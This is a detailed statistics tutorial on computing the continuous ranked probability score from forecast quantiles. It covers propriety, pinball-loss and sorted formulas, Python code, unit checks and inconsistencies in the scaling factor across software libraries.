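# Computing the continuous ranked probability score from forecast quantiles, and its skill score against climatology

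## What the score measures

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how well a probabilistic forecast of a quantity, such as temperature or river flow, matched the value that occurred. It is a scoring rule, a formula that takes the forecast distribution and the observed value and returns a single number. Lower scores are better. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most commonly used scoring rule for real-valued outcomes. Forecasters normally average the CRPS over many occasions, and they often assess a forecast's skill by comparing that average with the one for climatology, the distribution of past outcomes for the same place and season.

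### A temperature forecast as a curve and as a list

Suppose a forecaster expects tomorrow's noon temperature in a town to follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 18 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. The forecast's cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x), gives the probability that the temperature will be at or below x. Here F(15) is 0.16, F(18) is 0.5 and F(21) is 0.84, and F(x) rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as x increases. The CDF is also called the probability of non-exceedance, the name used in the tutorial *Continuous Ranked Probability Score (CRPS)* for the software library scores.

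A quantile comes from reading the curve the other way, from a probability back to a temperature. The quantile at level t is the value below which the forecast puts probability t. This forecast puts 90% of its probability below 21.8 °C, so 21.8 °C is its quantile at level 0.9. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, point out that a dense grid of quantiles amounts to an estimate of the whole distribution. A coarse grid gives a rougher sketch of it. Five levels, each in the middle of one fifth of the probability, give these values:

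| Level t | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile q (°C) | 14.2 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 19.6 | 21.8 |

In general there are M such values, sorted from q_1 to q_M, with levels t_1 to t_M, and y stands for the observation.

Many forecasts are produced as a list of values, with no formula for the distribution. Weather centres run a numerical model several times, often from slightly altered inputs, and each run gives one temperature for noon tomorrow. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each value in it is a member. Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, use "ensemble" more broadly for any set of M values that summarises a forecast distribution, whether the values are random draws or quantiles. Bröcker (2012) notes in *Evaluating raw ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score* that an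 ensemble converts easily into a CDF shaped like a staircase, flat between members and stepping up at each one. With equal weights, each step has height 1/M.

### The squared gap between forecast and observation

Suppose the thermometer reads 21 °C at noon. The observation has a CDF too, and a very simple one: it is 0 for every temperature below 21 and 1 from 21 upwards. The CRPS compares the forecast curve with this step:

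CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The integral adds up the squared vertical gap between the two curves over all temperatures x, where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Below 21 °C the gap is F(x). It is 0.5 at 18 °C, which gives a square of 0.25, and 0.84 just below 21 °C, which gives 0.71. Above 21 °C the gap is 1 − F(x), which starts at 0.16 and soon shrinks towards zero. Nearly all of the 1.81 °C score therefore comes from temperatures below 21 °C, because the forecast put most of its probability on values that proved too low.

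The score is the area under the squared gap. The heights are probabilities, which have no unit, and the widths are in degrees, so the score is in degrees. For a rainfall forecast it would be in millimetres. The lowest possible score is 0, which a forecast gets only by placing all its probability on the value that occurs.

For a normal forecast nobody needs to add up slices. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a closed formula. With mean μ, standard deviation σ and z = (y − μ)/σ, it is

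CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where Φ and φ are the CDF and the density of the standard normal distribution. In the example z is 1 and σ is 3, which gives 1.81 again. Anyone who looks the formula up in their paper will find the signs reversed, because Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards and put a minus in front of the integral. They add that users typically take the score the other way round, as a penalty, and that is the convention here.

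Descriptions of the CRPS often omit that the gap between the two curves is squared. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (Ruparell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), for example, introduces the score as the area between the curves, although its formula squares the gap. In the temperature example, that area is 3.50 °C, almost twice the CRPS.

For a single-valued forecast q, the CRPS is the absolute error, |q − y|. If the forecast is 18 °C and the observation is 21 °C, F is a step at 18 and the observation's step function is at 21. The squared difference between the steps is 1 from 18 to 21 and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the distance between them, 3 °C. By comparison, the distribution centred on 18 °C scores 1.81 °C.

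The CRPS scores a single number and a full distribution on one scale. *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables* (Gneiting, 2004) compares two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed near a wind farm on the Oregon–Washington border. In May 2003 the persistence forecast, which repeats the current wind speed, had a mean absolute error of 1.60 metres per second. This is also its mean CRPS. A statistical method that used measurements from several sites to forecast full distributions had a mean CRPS of 0.96 metres per second.

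CDFs have two further advantages over probability densities. Rainfall forecasts usually put a lump of probability on exactly zero, which a CDF shows as a jump but a density cannot represent without special treatment. Using CDFs also lets the CRPS reward near misses, whereas several older scoring rules depend heavily or entirely on the density at the exact value that occurred and give no credit for probability placed nearby. If the outcome is 21 °C, a single-value forecast of 20 °C scores 1 and one of 10 °C scores 11.

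### Why stating one's real belief gives the best expected score

For any temperature x, the forecast gives a probability that the outcome will be at or below x. The squared gap at x is the Brier score of that probability, a standard measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events introduced by Glenn Brier in 1950. The CRPS is the integral of the Brier scores over all thresholds x. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, built the score this way. They imagined paying a person based on their stated probability at one threshold. A person who does not know which threshold will count should state honest probabilities at all of them. The payment would still depend heavily on the arbitrary choice of threshold, so Matheson and Winkler integrated over all thresholds.

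The score is meant to be proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected result by stating the distribution they believe. A score is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Some plausible scores are not proper. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2016) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.4, where the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. An honest forecast of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.48, but a forecast of 0 has an expected penalty of only 0.40, so this score encourages forecasters to exaggerate. If the distance is squared, as in the Brier score, the honest forecast has the lower expected penalty, at 0.24 compared with 0.40.

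The same argument, repeated at every threshold, shows that the CRPS is proper. Let G be the true distribution of the outcome. At a threshold x the observation's step equals 1 with probability G(x) and 0 with probability 1 − G(x), so the expected squared gap is

G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F² = G(1 − G) + (F − G)²

Multiplying out both sides confirms the equality. Integrating over x gives the expected score:

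Expected CRPS = ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx + ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

The forecast F appears only in the second integral, which is never negative and is 0 when F equals G. So any forecast other than the true distribution G scores strictly worse on average, provided the distributions have finite means. The first integral doesn't depend on F and measures how spread out the outcomes are. Matheson and Winkler interpret the second integral as a reward for honesty and the first as a reward for "expertise or sharpness", since G is narrower for a forecaster with better information.

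Suppose the true distribution is normal, with mean 18 °C and standard deviation 3 °C, and five forecasters give different forecasts. All figures are in °C.

| Stated forecast | First integral | Second integral | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 18, standard deviation 3 (the truth) | 1.69 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Mean 18, standard deviation 1.5 | 1.69 | 0.14 | 1.83 |
| Mean 18, standard deviation 5 | 1.69 | 0.14 | 1.83 |
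| Mean 20, standard deviation 3 | 1.69 | 0.37 | 2.06 |
| 18 exactly | 1.69 | 0.70 | 2.39 |

The much too narrow forecast and the much too wide one have the same expected score to two decimal places. Ruparell and colleagues at ECMWF warn that a high CRPS can come from too much spread, too little spread or a systematic bias, and that the cause can't be identified from the score alone.

The table gives expected scores, and the ranking can easily reverse on a single day. If the observed temperature is 21 °C, the wrongly centred forecast (mean 20) scores 0.83, while the true distribution scores 1.81. A single case is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so verification uses average scores.

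The square in the definition is also needed to keep the score proper. If the score were the plain area between the curves, a forecaster who believed in the normal distribution above would expect a penalty of 3.39 °C for reporting it but only 2.39 °C for claiming to be certain of 18 °C. Zamo and Naveau prove the general result for ensembles, that with the absolute gap the best ensemble has every member at the median.

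### Where the score came from

The word "ranked" comes from an older score for ordered categories, such as cold, mild and warm. Edward Epstein introduced the ranked probability score in 1969, in a short note in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology*. It compares cumulative probabilities category by category, and the CRPS does the same on a continuous scale. In their 1973 report, Matheson and Winkler showed that their rule is equivalent to Epstein's if only a finite set of equally weighted thresholds counts. According to a footnote in the report, a researcher named Brown had apparently reached an equivalent rule by another route. Later authors usually cite the published article, Matheson and Winkler (1976), *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, for the definition. However, Gneiting still called the origins "unclear" in 2004 and listed papers by Staël von Holstein (1977) and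 Unger (1985) alongside it.

Wide use came later, when ensemble forecasting made probabilistic predictions of almost every weather variable routine. *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014), the abstract of an invited conference talk, dates the particular importance of Epstein's score to that change. Hans Hersbach worked out the continuous version for ensemble prediction systems in 2000. Gneiting and Raftery then placed it in a general theory of proper scores, which reached a wide statistical readership through their 2007 paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*.

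### When the forecast is only a handful of numbers

The integral asks for F at every x. A forecaster who issues a normal distribution supplies that, but most forecasts reach the person who must score them as a few quantiles or a few dozen ensemble members. Take the five quantiles from the first table and discard the normal curve behind them. The simplest course is to treat them as a staircase with steps of 0.2 and integrate strip by strip against the observation of 21 °C:

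| Strip (°C) | Width | Gap | Width × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2 to 16.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.088 |
| 16.4 to 18.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.256 |
| 18.0 to 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.576 |
| 19.6 to 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.896 |
| 21.0 to 21.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.032 |

The strips add up to 1.85 °C, compared with 1.81 °C for the full curve. The forecast and the observation are the same in both calculations, so the 0.04 °C difference comes entirely from using five points instead of the whole distribution.

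An error of that size matters only when it differs between the forecasts being compared, which it often does. Zamo and Naveau consider the case where one forecast is a formula, whose score is exact, and the other is an ensemble, whose score can only be estimated. The unknown error in the estimate can then lead to the wrong choice of the better forecast. The size of the error depends on the number of values, the levels they stand for, and what one assumes about the distribution between and beyond them.

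## Computing the score from equally spaced quantiles

The strips in the temperature example depend on the observation. If the forecast consists of M quantiles at the midpoint levels (i − 0.5)/M, for i from 1 to M, a shorter calculation gives exactly the same score using only absolute differences. Each midpoint level lies in the middle of one of M equal shares of the probability. The five levels in the temperature example are midpoint levels. For M = 10, the midpoint levels run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1.

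### Error minus spread

1. Sort the forecast values so that q_1 is the smallest and q_M the largest.
2. Average the absolute differences between the forecast values and the observation. This is the error term.
3. Add up the absolute differences between all pairs of forecast values, counting each pair in both orders, and divide by 2M². This is the spread term.
4. Subtract the spread term from the error term.

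As a formula:

CRPS = (1/M) Σ_i |q_i − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ_i Σ_j |q_i − q_j|

Take the quantiles 12, 15, 17, 19 and 24 °C at levels 0.1 to 0.9, and an observation of 20 °C. The absolute differences from the observation are 8, 5, 3, 1 and 4. They add up to 21, and 21/5 gives an error term of 4.20 °C. The differences between the forecast values fill a square table:

| | 12 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 24 | Row sum |
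|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| 17 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| 19 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| 24 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 33 |

The row sums add to 112. Dividing by 2 × 25 = 50 gives a spread term of 2.24 °C, so the score is 4.20 − 2.24 = 1.96 °C. For the earlier list of 14.2, 16.4, 18.0, 19.6 and 21.8 °C and a reading of 21 °C, the same steps give 3.32 − 1.47 = 1.85 °C, matching the total of the strips.

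The formula is a special case of a result by Gneiting and Raftery. For any forecast distribution F with a finite mean,

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from F and E stands for the expected value. Drawing from a list of M equally weighted values means picking one of them at random. E|X − y| is then the average over the M values, and E|X − X′| is the average over all M² cells of the table. The zeros on the diagonal count too, because two independent draws can land on the same value. A divisor of M(M − 1) leaves the diagonal out, which suits random draws rather than quantiles. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, refer to Grimit and colleagues (2006) for the version that works directly on a list of values.

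### The same score as an area

Now treat the five values as a staircase F that rises by 0.2 at each of them. As before, the gap is F below the observation and 1 − F above it. In both places

gap² = gap − F(1 − F)

since F² = F − F(1 − F), and (1 − F)² = (1 − F) − F(1 − F). Each strip of the area therefore splits into a part that uses the plain gap and a part that uses F(1 − F):

| Strip (°C) | Width | F | Gap | Width × gap | Width × F(1 − F) | Width × gap² |
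|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 15 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 15 to 17 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 17 to 19 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 19 to 20 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 20 to 24 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | | 4.20 | 2.24 | 1.96 |

The totals equal the error term, the spread term and the score for any list and any observation. The area under the gap equals the error term because the gap at a temperature x is the share of forecast values on the far side of x from the observation. The value 12 adds 1/5 to the gap from 12 to 20 and nothing elsewhere, contributing 8/5 to the area. In general, q_i contributes |q_i − y|/M, and the M contributions add up to the error term. Zamo and Naveau derive the same equality in an appendix. A program that doesn't square the gap therefore computes the mean absolute error.

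The spread term comes from integrating F(1 − F), which at x is the share of the M² ordered pairs whose first value is at or below x and whose second value is above it. The pair (12, 24) counts at every x between 12 and 24, a range of 12 degrees, and the reversed pair (24, 12) never counts. Each pair of different values therefore adds its distance once, divided by M². The table of pairs lists every distance twice, so its sum is divided by 2M².

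### The same score from pinball losses

The pinball loss grades a single quantile. For a quantile q at level t it is

- t × (y − q) if the observation y is at or above q,
- (1 − t) × (q − y) if y is below q.

An observation should fall below the 0.9 quantile nine times in ten, so the loss is 0.9 for an observation one degree above that quantile and only 0.1 for one a degree below it. For a continuous outcome, the expected loss at level t is lowest when q is the true quantile at that level (*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, 2021). In *CRPS Learning* (2021), Berrisch and Ziel list "quantile loss", "quantile score" and "asymmetric piecewise linear score" as names for this loss.

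In the example, four quantiles lie below the observation of 20 °C and take the weight t. The quantile of 24 °C lies above it and takes the weight 1 − 0.9 = 0.1:

| Quantile | Level t | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.50 |
| 17 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.50 |
| 19 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.40 |

The losses add up to 4.90, their mean is 0.98, and twice the mean is 1.96 °C.

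One identity explains the match. For any q, y and t,

2 × pinball loss = |y − q| + (2t − 1)(y − q)

If y is at or above q, the right-hand side is (y − q) + (2t − 1)(y − q) = 2t(y − q). If y is below q, it is (q − y) − (2t − 1)(q − y) = 2(1 − t)(q − y). Both are twice the pinball loss. Applied to the example, the identity separates an absolute error from a remainder that may be positive or negative:

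| Quantile | Absolute error | (2t − 1)(y − q) | Twice the pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | −0.8 × 8 = −6.4 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 5 | −0.4 × 5 = −2.0 | 3.0 |
| 17 | 3 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 3.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 4 | 0.8 × (−4) = −3.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 4.20 | −2.24 | 1.96 |

The absolute errors average to the error term by definition. The mean of the remainders is minus the spread term, which takes a little more work to see, because each remainder contains y and the spread term does not. At midpoint levels 2t_i − 1 equals (2i − M − 1)/M. For M = 5 these factors are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and they always sum to zero, so y drops out of the total. What remains is

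mean remainder = −(1/M²) Σ_i (2i − M − 1) q_i

The sum on the right is half the total of the pair table. In a sorted list, q_i is the larger member of i − 1 pairs and the smaller member of M − i pairs, so it enters the sum of distances i − 1 times with a plus sign and M − i times with a minus sign. Its net coefficient is therefore 2i − M − 1. Dividing the sum by M² gives the spread term.

### Why midpoint levels make the match exact

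Many accounts present the pinball route as an approximation. The link they start from is an exact formula for any forecast distribution with a finite mean, which appears for example in *TabICLv2* (2026), the description of a model for predicting columns of data tables:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ 2 × pinball loss of Q(t) at level t dt, for t from 0 to 1

where Q(t) is the forecast's quantile at level t. Berrisch and Ziel replace the integral with 2/M times a sum over M levels, and the result converges to the CRPS as M grows.

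For a staircase, the sum is exact without taking that limit. The staircase's quantile is constant at q_i between the levels (i − 1)/M and i/M. With q_i and y fixed, the pinball loss is linear in t, so its average over that slice is its value at the midpoint, t_i = (i − 0.5)/M. The integral of twice the pinball loss over each slice is therefore 1/M times its value at t_i, and the slices add up to twice the mean pinball loss. In the example, the quantile is 12 °C for all levels from 0 to 0.2. Twice the pinball loss rises linearly from 0 to 3.2 over that slice, so its average is the 1.6 in the table.

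The approximation occurs earlier, when five quantiles replace a smooth curve. For the normal forecast, this accounts for the difference between 1.85 °C and 1.81 °C.

Bröcker established this relation between the CRPS of a staircase and the quantile score in 2012. The score is a sum of separate losses, one per value, and each loss has its lowest expected value at the true quantile for its own level, so the best M values to report are the true quantiles at the midpoint levels. Zamo and Naveau credit Bröcker with this result and therefore call such a list the "optimal" ensemble.

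The match also depends on the quantiles being sorted. Models that fit each level separately sometimes produce quantiles in the wrong order. Suppose the example list is 12, 17, 15, 19, 24, with 17 labelled as the 0.3 quantile and 15 as the 0.5 quantile. The pair table does not depend on order, so error minus spread is still 1.96. But the pinball losses at levels 0.3 and 0.5 change from 1.5 each to 0.9 and 2.5, and twice the mean becomes 2.12. Sorting first removes the discrepancy and never raises the pinball total.

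### Sorting in place of the pair table

The argument about plus and minus signs also gives a faster way to compute the spread term:

Spread term = (1/M²) Σ_i (2i − M − 1) q_i

For M = 5 the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The products are −48, −30, 0, 38 and 96. Their sum is 56, and 56/25 = 2.24, the same value we got from the 25 differences in the pair table.

Sorting saves little work for five values. For M values, the table has M² cells, whereas sorting takes a number of steps proportional to M log M and the sum adds only M more. With 50 ensemble members, that is 2,500 cells against roughly 280 steps, repeated at every grid point of a weather map. With 10,000 simulated values, it is 100 million cells against about 130,000 steps. Samples this large come from Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which simulate draws from a distribution that has no convenient formula. Jordan and colleagues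 wrote efficient routines for such samples in their R package scoringRules. If a model already supplies its quantiles in order, only the sum is needed.

Their package uses an equivalent formula that skips the separate error term:

CRPS = (2/M²) Σ_i (q_i − y)(M × 1{y < q_i} − i + ½)

The products for the example are 4, 7.5, 7.5, 3.5 and 2, which add up to 24.5. Multiplying by 2/25 gives a score of 1.96. Each product is M times the pinball loss in the earlier table, so this is the pinball calculation with the levels written out. Jordan and colleagues trace the formula to Murphy (1970), who reported it for the discrete forerunner of the CRPS.

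Taillardat and colleagues (2016) give another sorted version, which uses the mean of the values and a weighted mean, (1/(M(M − 1))) Σ_i (i − 1) q_i. In the example these are 17.4 and 10.1. The mean minus twice the weighted mean is −2.8, and adding that to the error term gives 1.40, the score with divisor M(M − 1). *Ensemble forecasts*, a documentation page for the Python library scoringrules (not the similarly named R package), multiplies the −2.8 by (M − 1)/M, which restores −2.24 and a score of 1.96.

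NVIDIA's *Source code for physicsnemo.metrics.general.crps* implements the sorted spread term, with comments that derive the multipliers line by line. It divides by M² by default and has an option to divide by M(M − 1) instead. The formula for this term in Zamo and Naveau's appendix has a misprint that sums over both i and j instead of only i. Used as printed, it makes the term M times too large.

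The whole calculation fits in a few lines of Python:

```python
import numpy as np

def crps_midpoint(q, y):
    q = np.sort(np.asarray(q, dtype=float))
    M = len(q)
    i = np.arange(1, M + 1)
    error = np.mean(np.abs(q - y))
    spread = np.sum((2 * i - M - 1) * q) / M**2
    return error - spread
```

The call `crps_midpoint([12, 15, 17, 19, 24], 20)` returns 1.96, apart from rounding in the last decimal places.

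### Quick checks on code

A few inputs with known answers catch most mistakes.

For a single forecast value, the score must equal the absolute error. With M = 1, the only midpoint level is 0.5 and the spread term is 0, so a forecast of 17 and an observation of 20 give a score of 3. *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024) relies on this equality to compare distributions with single-value forecasts.

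Adding the same number to every forecast value and to the observation must leave the score unchanged. The shifted list 17, 20, 22, 24, 29 with an observation of 25 also scores 1.96. This check catches a common mistake with the sorted formula in languages that count from 0. If i runs from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the multipliers become −6, −4, −2, 0 and 2, and the formula gives 8.92 for the original example and 10.92 for the shifted one.

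Doubling every forecast value and the observation must double the score, here to 3.92. Converting the example to Fahrenheit tests both rules together. The forecast values become 53.6, 59.0, 62.6, 66.2 and 75.2 °F, the observation becomes 68 °F, and the score must be 1.8 times as large, about 3.53 °F.

Listing every forecast value twice leaves the staircase the same, so the score must also stay the same. When five values become ten, the score stays at 1.96 with divisor M² but rises from 1.40 to 1.71 with divisor M(M − 1), so this check shows which divisor a library uses.

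Finally, the example itself must return 1.96. Other results point to particular errors:

| Result for the example | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| −0.28 | The code adds both orders of each pair but does not halve the sum |
| 0.98 | The code returns the mean pinball loss without doubling it |
| 1.40 | The divisor is M(M − 1) |
| 2.33 | The levels are i/(M + 1) instead of midpoint levels |
| 3.08 | The code counts each pair once and still halves the sum |
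| 4.20 | The spread term is missing, or the gap has no square |

A CRPS is never negative, so the −0.28 is wrong. The other results look plausible, as does the result of applying the sorted formula to an unsorted list. With the quantiles in the order 19, 12, 24, 15, 17, the spread term is −0.08 and the score is 4.28.

### The missing factor of two

Several libraries return the 0.98 in that table by design. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, the function *mean_pinball_loss* computes the pinball loss as defined above. Averaging its results over the five levels of the example gives 0.98. In its documentation, a prediction that is one unit too low for one of three observations, at level 0.1, gives 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.03. The documentation also calls the loss at level 0.5 "equivalent to" the mean absolute error. The same predictions minimise both, but the function returns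 half the mean absolute error.

It is easier to go wrong with a function that has CRPS in its name, because it may leave out the factor of 2. k-diagram's *kdiagram.utils.compute_crps* averages the plain pinball losses, and by that formula the example scores 0.98. The documentation from Nixtla, a company that publishes forecasting software, also defines its multi-quantile loss as a plain average. The same page writes the CRPS as the integral of the pinball loss without the 2, but includes the 2 in its formula for a scaled CRPS. The scoringrules page on ensemble forecasts is also inconsistent, omitting the 2 from an integral and including it in the sum below. The library's function for quantile forecasts, scoringrules.crps_quantile, includes the factor and gives 1.96.

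Other developers build the 2 into the loss so that the loss at level 0.5 equals the absolute error. The R package mlr3forecast reports twice the mean pinball loss for this reason, and the function *quantile_score* in the R package scoringutils includes the 2 in its definition of the pinball loss. Doubling either package's output again would give 3.92 for the example. PostForecasts' *Evaluation metrics* avoids the ambiguity with separate functions, `pinball` for the plain loss and `crps` for twice its mean.

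A function's description is weak evidence of what it returns, because documentation and code do not always agree. In PyTorch Forecasting's *Source code for pytorch_forecasting.metrics.quantile*, the quantile loss at level 0.5 is described as half the mean absolute error, but the code multiplies every loss by 2. The default levels, 0.02, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.98, are unevenly spaced, so a plain average over them is not the staircase score. In AutoGluon, a machine-learning library, the metric is described as the mean quantile loss, also known as the mean pinball loss, but the code returns twice the mean.

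Omitting the factor of 2 matters only when comparing scores from different sources, because halving all the scores leaves their ranking and ratios unchanged. For example, a library that omits the factor reports a quantile forecast's true CRPS of 1.96 °C as 0.98 °C, so the forecast would seem to beat a normal forecast whose closed formula gives 1.50 °C. The single-value check shows which convention a function uses. For a quantile of 17 at level 0.5 and an observation of 20, the function returns 3 if it includes the factor and 1.5 if it omits it.

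## What the absolute-error and spread terms each do

The error term measures how far the forecast values fall from the observation, in the observation's units, and is 0 only for a perfect forecast. If it were the whole score, a forecaster would get the best expected result by reporting a single value with no spread, however uncertain they were. Subtracting the spread term with a factor of one half removes that incentive exactly, and no other factor does.

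### The error term alone favours the median

Suppose a forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 12, 15, 17, 19 or 24 °C. The honest forecast is that list. Its expected error term is the average of the 25 cells in the earlier pair table, 112/25 = 4.48 °C. If the forecaster writes 17 five times instead, the expected error term is (5 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 7)/5 = 3.20 °C. The second forecast has the lower expected error even though it leaves out everything the forecaster knows about the range.

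Zamo and Naveau proved that the same thing happens with any distribution, because each forecast value adds its own expected distance from the outcome, and that distance is smallest for the median. After the spread term is subtracted, the honest list scores 4.48 − 2.24 = 2.24 °C, while the repeated median still scores 3.20 °C.

When a forecasting model is trained on a loss without a pairwise term, this problem appears as a collapse of the ensemble. *AlignPre* (2026) analyses a training objective that scores each generated short-range rain forecast separately. Under this objective, a single fixed forecast reaches the lowest possible expected loss, so producing varied forecasts cannot lower it.

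Squaring the distances does not make the score proper. The mean squared distance between the forecast values and the observation equals the squared error of the forecast's mean plus the forecast's variance. Statisticians have used this sum, called the predictive model choice criterion, to choose between models. Gneiting and Raftery point out that a forecaster gets the best expected score by quoting the mean with complete certainty.

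### Why the factor is one half

Let F be the forecast's probability that the outcome is at or below some threshold x, and G the true probability. The plain gap at x is 1 − F with probability G, and F with probability 1 − G. Its expected value is

G(1 − F) + (1 − G)F = F(1 − F) + G(1 − G) + (F − G)²

The left-hand side is a straight line in F, so its lowest point is always at an end, 0 or 1. This is the preference for false certainty again, one threshold at a time. Integrating the right-hand side over x gives three parts:

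Expected error term = spread term of the forecast + spread term of the true distribution + ∫ (F − G)² dx

The expected absolute-error term contains the forecast's spread term exactly once. Subtracting the spread term once leaves the expected CRPS derived earlier, which is lowest when F equals G. Subtracting less would penalize spread itself, and subtracting more would reward it.

Let k be the number of times a formula subtracts the spread term. The CRPS has k = 1. Subtracting the whole mean pairwise difference, without the half, means k = 2. At a threshold with true probability G, the forecaster's best statement is ½ + (G − ½)/k, cut off at 0 and 1:

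| True probability G | Best statement, k = 0.5 | Best statement, k = 1 | Best statement, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With k = 0.5 the forecaster should exaggerate, and with k = 2 hedge towards one half. The top row shows that with k = 2 the forecaster should state a 25% chance of a temperature below a value that is itself too low to occur. Each extra degree of impossible temperatures covered this way lowers the expected score by 0.125 °C, so widening the forecast always improves the score and there is no best forecast.

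The normal distribution shows the same thing with a single adjustable number. Let the truth be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the forecast have the right mean but standard deviation s. The difference between a forecast draw and the outcome is normal with variance 1 + s², and a normal variable with mean 0 has a mean absolute value of √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Two forecast draws differ by 2s/√π on average, half of which is s/√π. Therefore

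Expected CRPS = √(2/π) × √(1 + s²) − s/√π

| s | Error term | Spread term | CRPS | Full mean difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.798 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 0.892 | 0.282 | 0.610 | 0.328 |
| 1 | 1.128 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 1.784 | 1.128 | 0.656 | −0.473 |
| 4 | 3.290 | 2.257 | 1.033 | −1.224 |

The absolute-error term is lowest at s = 0, while the CRPS is lowest at s = 1, the true value. The values in the last column keep falling as s grows. Changing the factor on the spread term from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the best s to 0.69, and changing it to 0.6 moves the best s to 1.60. If the factor is about 0.71 or higher, there is no best s.

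*Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) uses the same formula, in units of the ensemble mean's typical error, to calculate how much a mismatch between spread and error reduces skill.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, show that for a large family of distance-like functions, including the absolute difference, the mean distance to the outcome minus half the mean distance between two forecast draws is a proper score. With squared distances, half the mean distance between draws equals the forecast's variance, and subtracting it leaves only the squared error of the forecast mean. That score is proper, but unlike the score with absolute distances, it does not depend on the forecast's spread.

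### Does a wider forecast score better?

A forecaster cannot always lower the score by widening the forecast, because widening raises the error term as well as the spread that the formula subtracts. The hydrologists' guide from ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, discusses this issue, including the question of what happens if the spread is "incredibly wide".

Take the list 12, 15, 17, 19, 24 with an observation of 20 °C, and multiply each value's distance from the median, 17, by a stretch factor:

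| Stretch factor | Forecast values | Error term | Spread term | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17, 17, 17, 17, 17 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 14.5, 16, 17, 18, 20.5 | 3.00 | 1.12 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 12, 15, 17, 19, 24 | 4.20 | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 7, 13, 17, 21, 31 | 7.00 | 4.48 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 2, 11, 17, 23, 38 | 10.20 | 6.72 | 3.48 |

Replacing a single value with the half-width list leaves the error term unchanged, so the whole increase in the spread term lowers the score. Doubling the width of the original list adds 2.24 to the spread term but 2.80 to the error term, so the score rises.

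The spread term never exceeds the error term. Two forecast values are at most as far apart as the sum of their distances from the observation, |q_i − q_j| ≤ |q_i − y| + |q_j − y|. Averaging this inequality over all pairs shows that the mean pairwise difference is at most twice the error term, so the spread term, which is half that mean difference, is at most the error term.

*Accuracy-Reliability Cost Function for Empirical Variance Estimation* (2018) shows that, for a normal forecast and a single observation at distance e from the forecast's mean, the score is lowest when the standard deviation is e/√(ln 2), about 1.20 times e. In the opening example, the forecast's mean was 18 °C and the observation was 21 °C, so the best standard deviation in hindsight was 3.60 °C. That would have scored 1.78 °C, only slightly better than the 1.81 °C for a standard deviation of 3 °C. Standard deviations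 of 10 °C and 20 °C would have scored 2.69 °C and 4.85 °C. For very wide forecasts, each further degree of standard deviation adds about 0.23 °C to the score.

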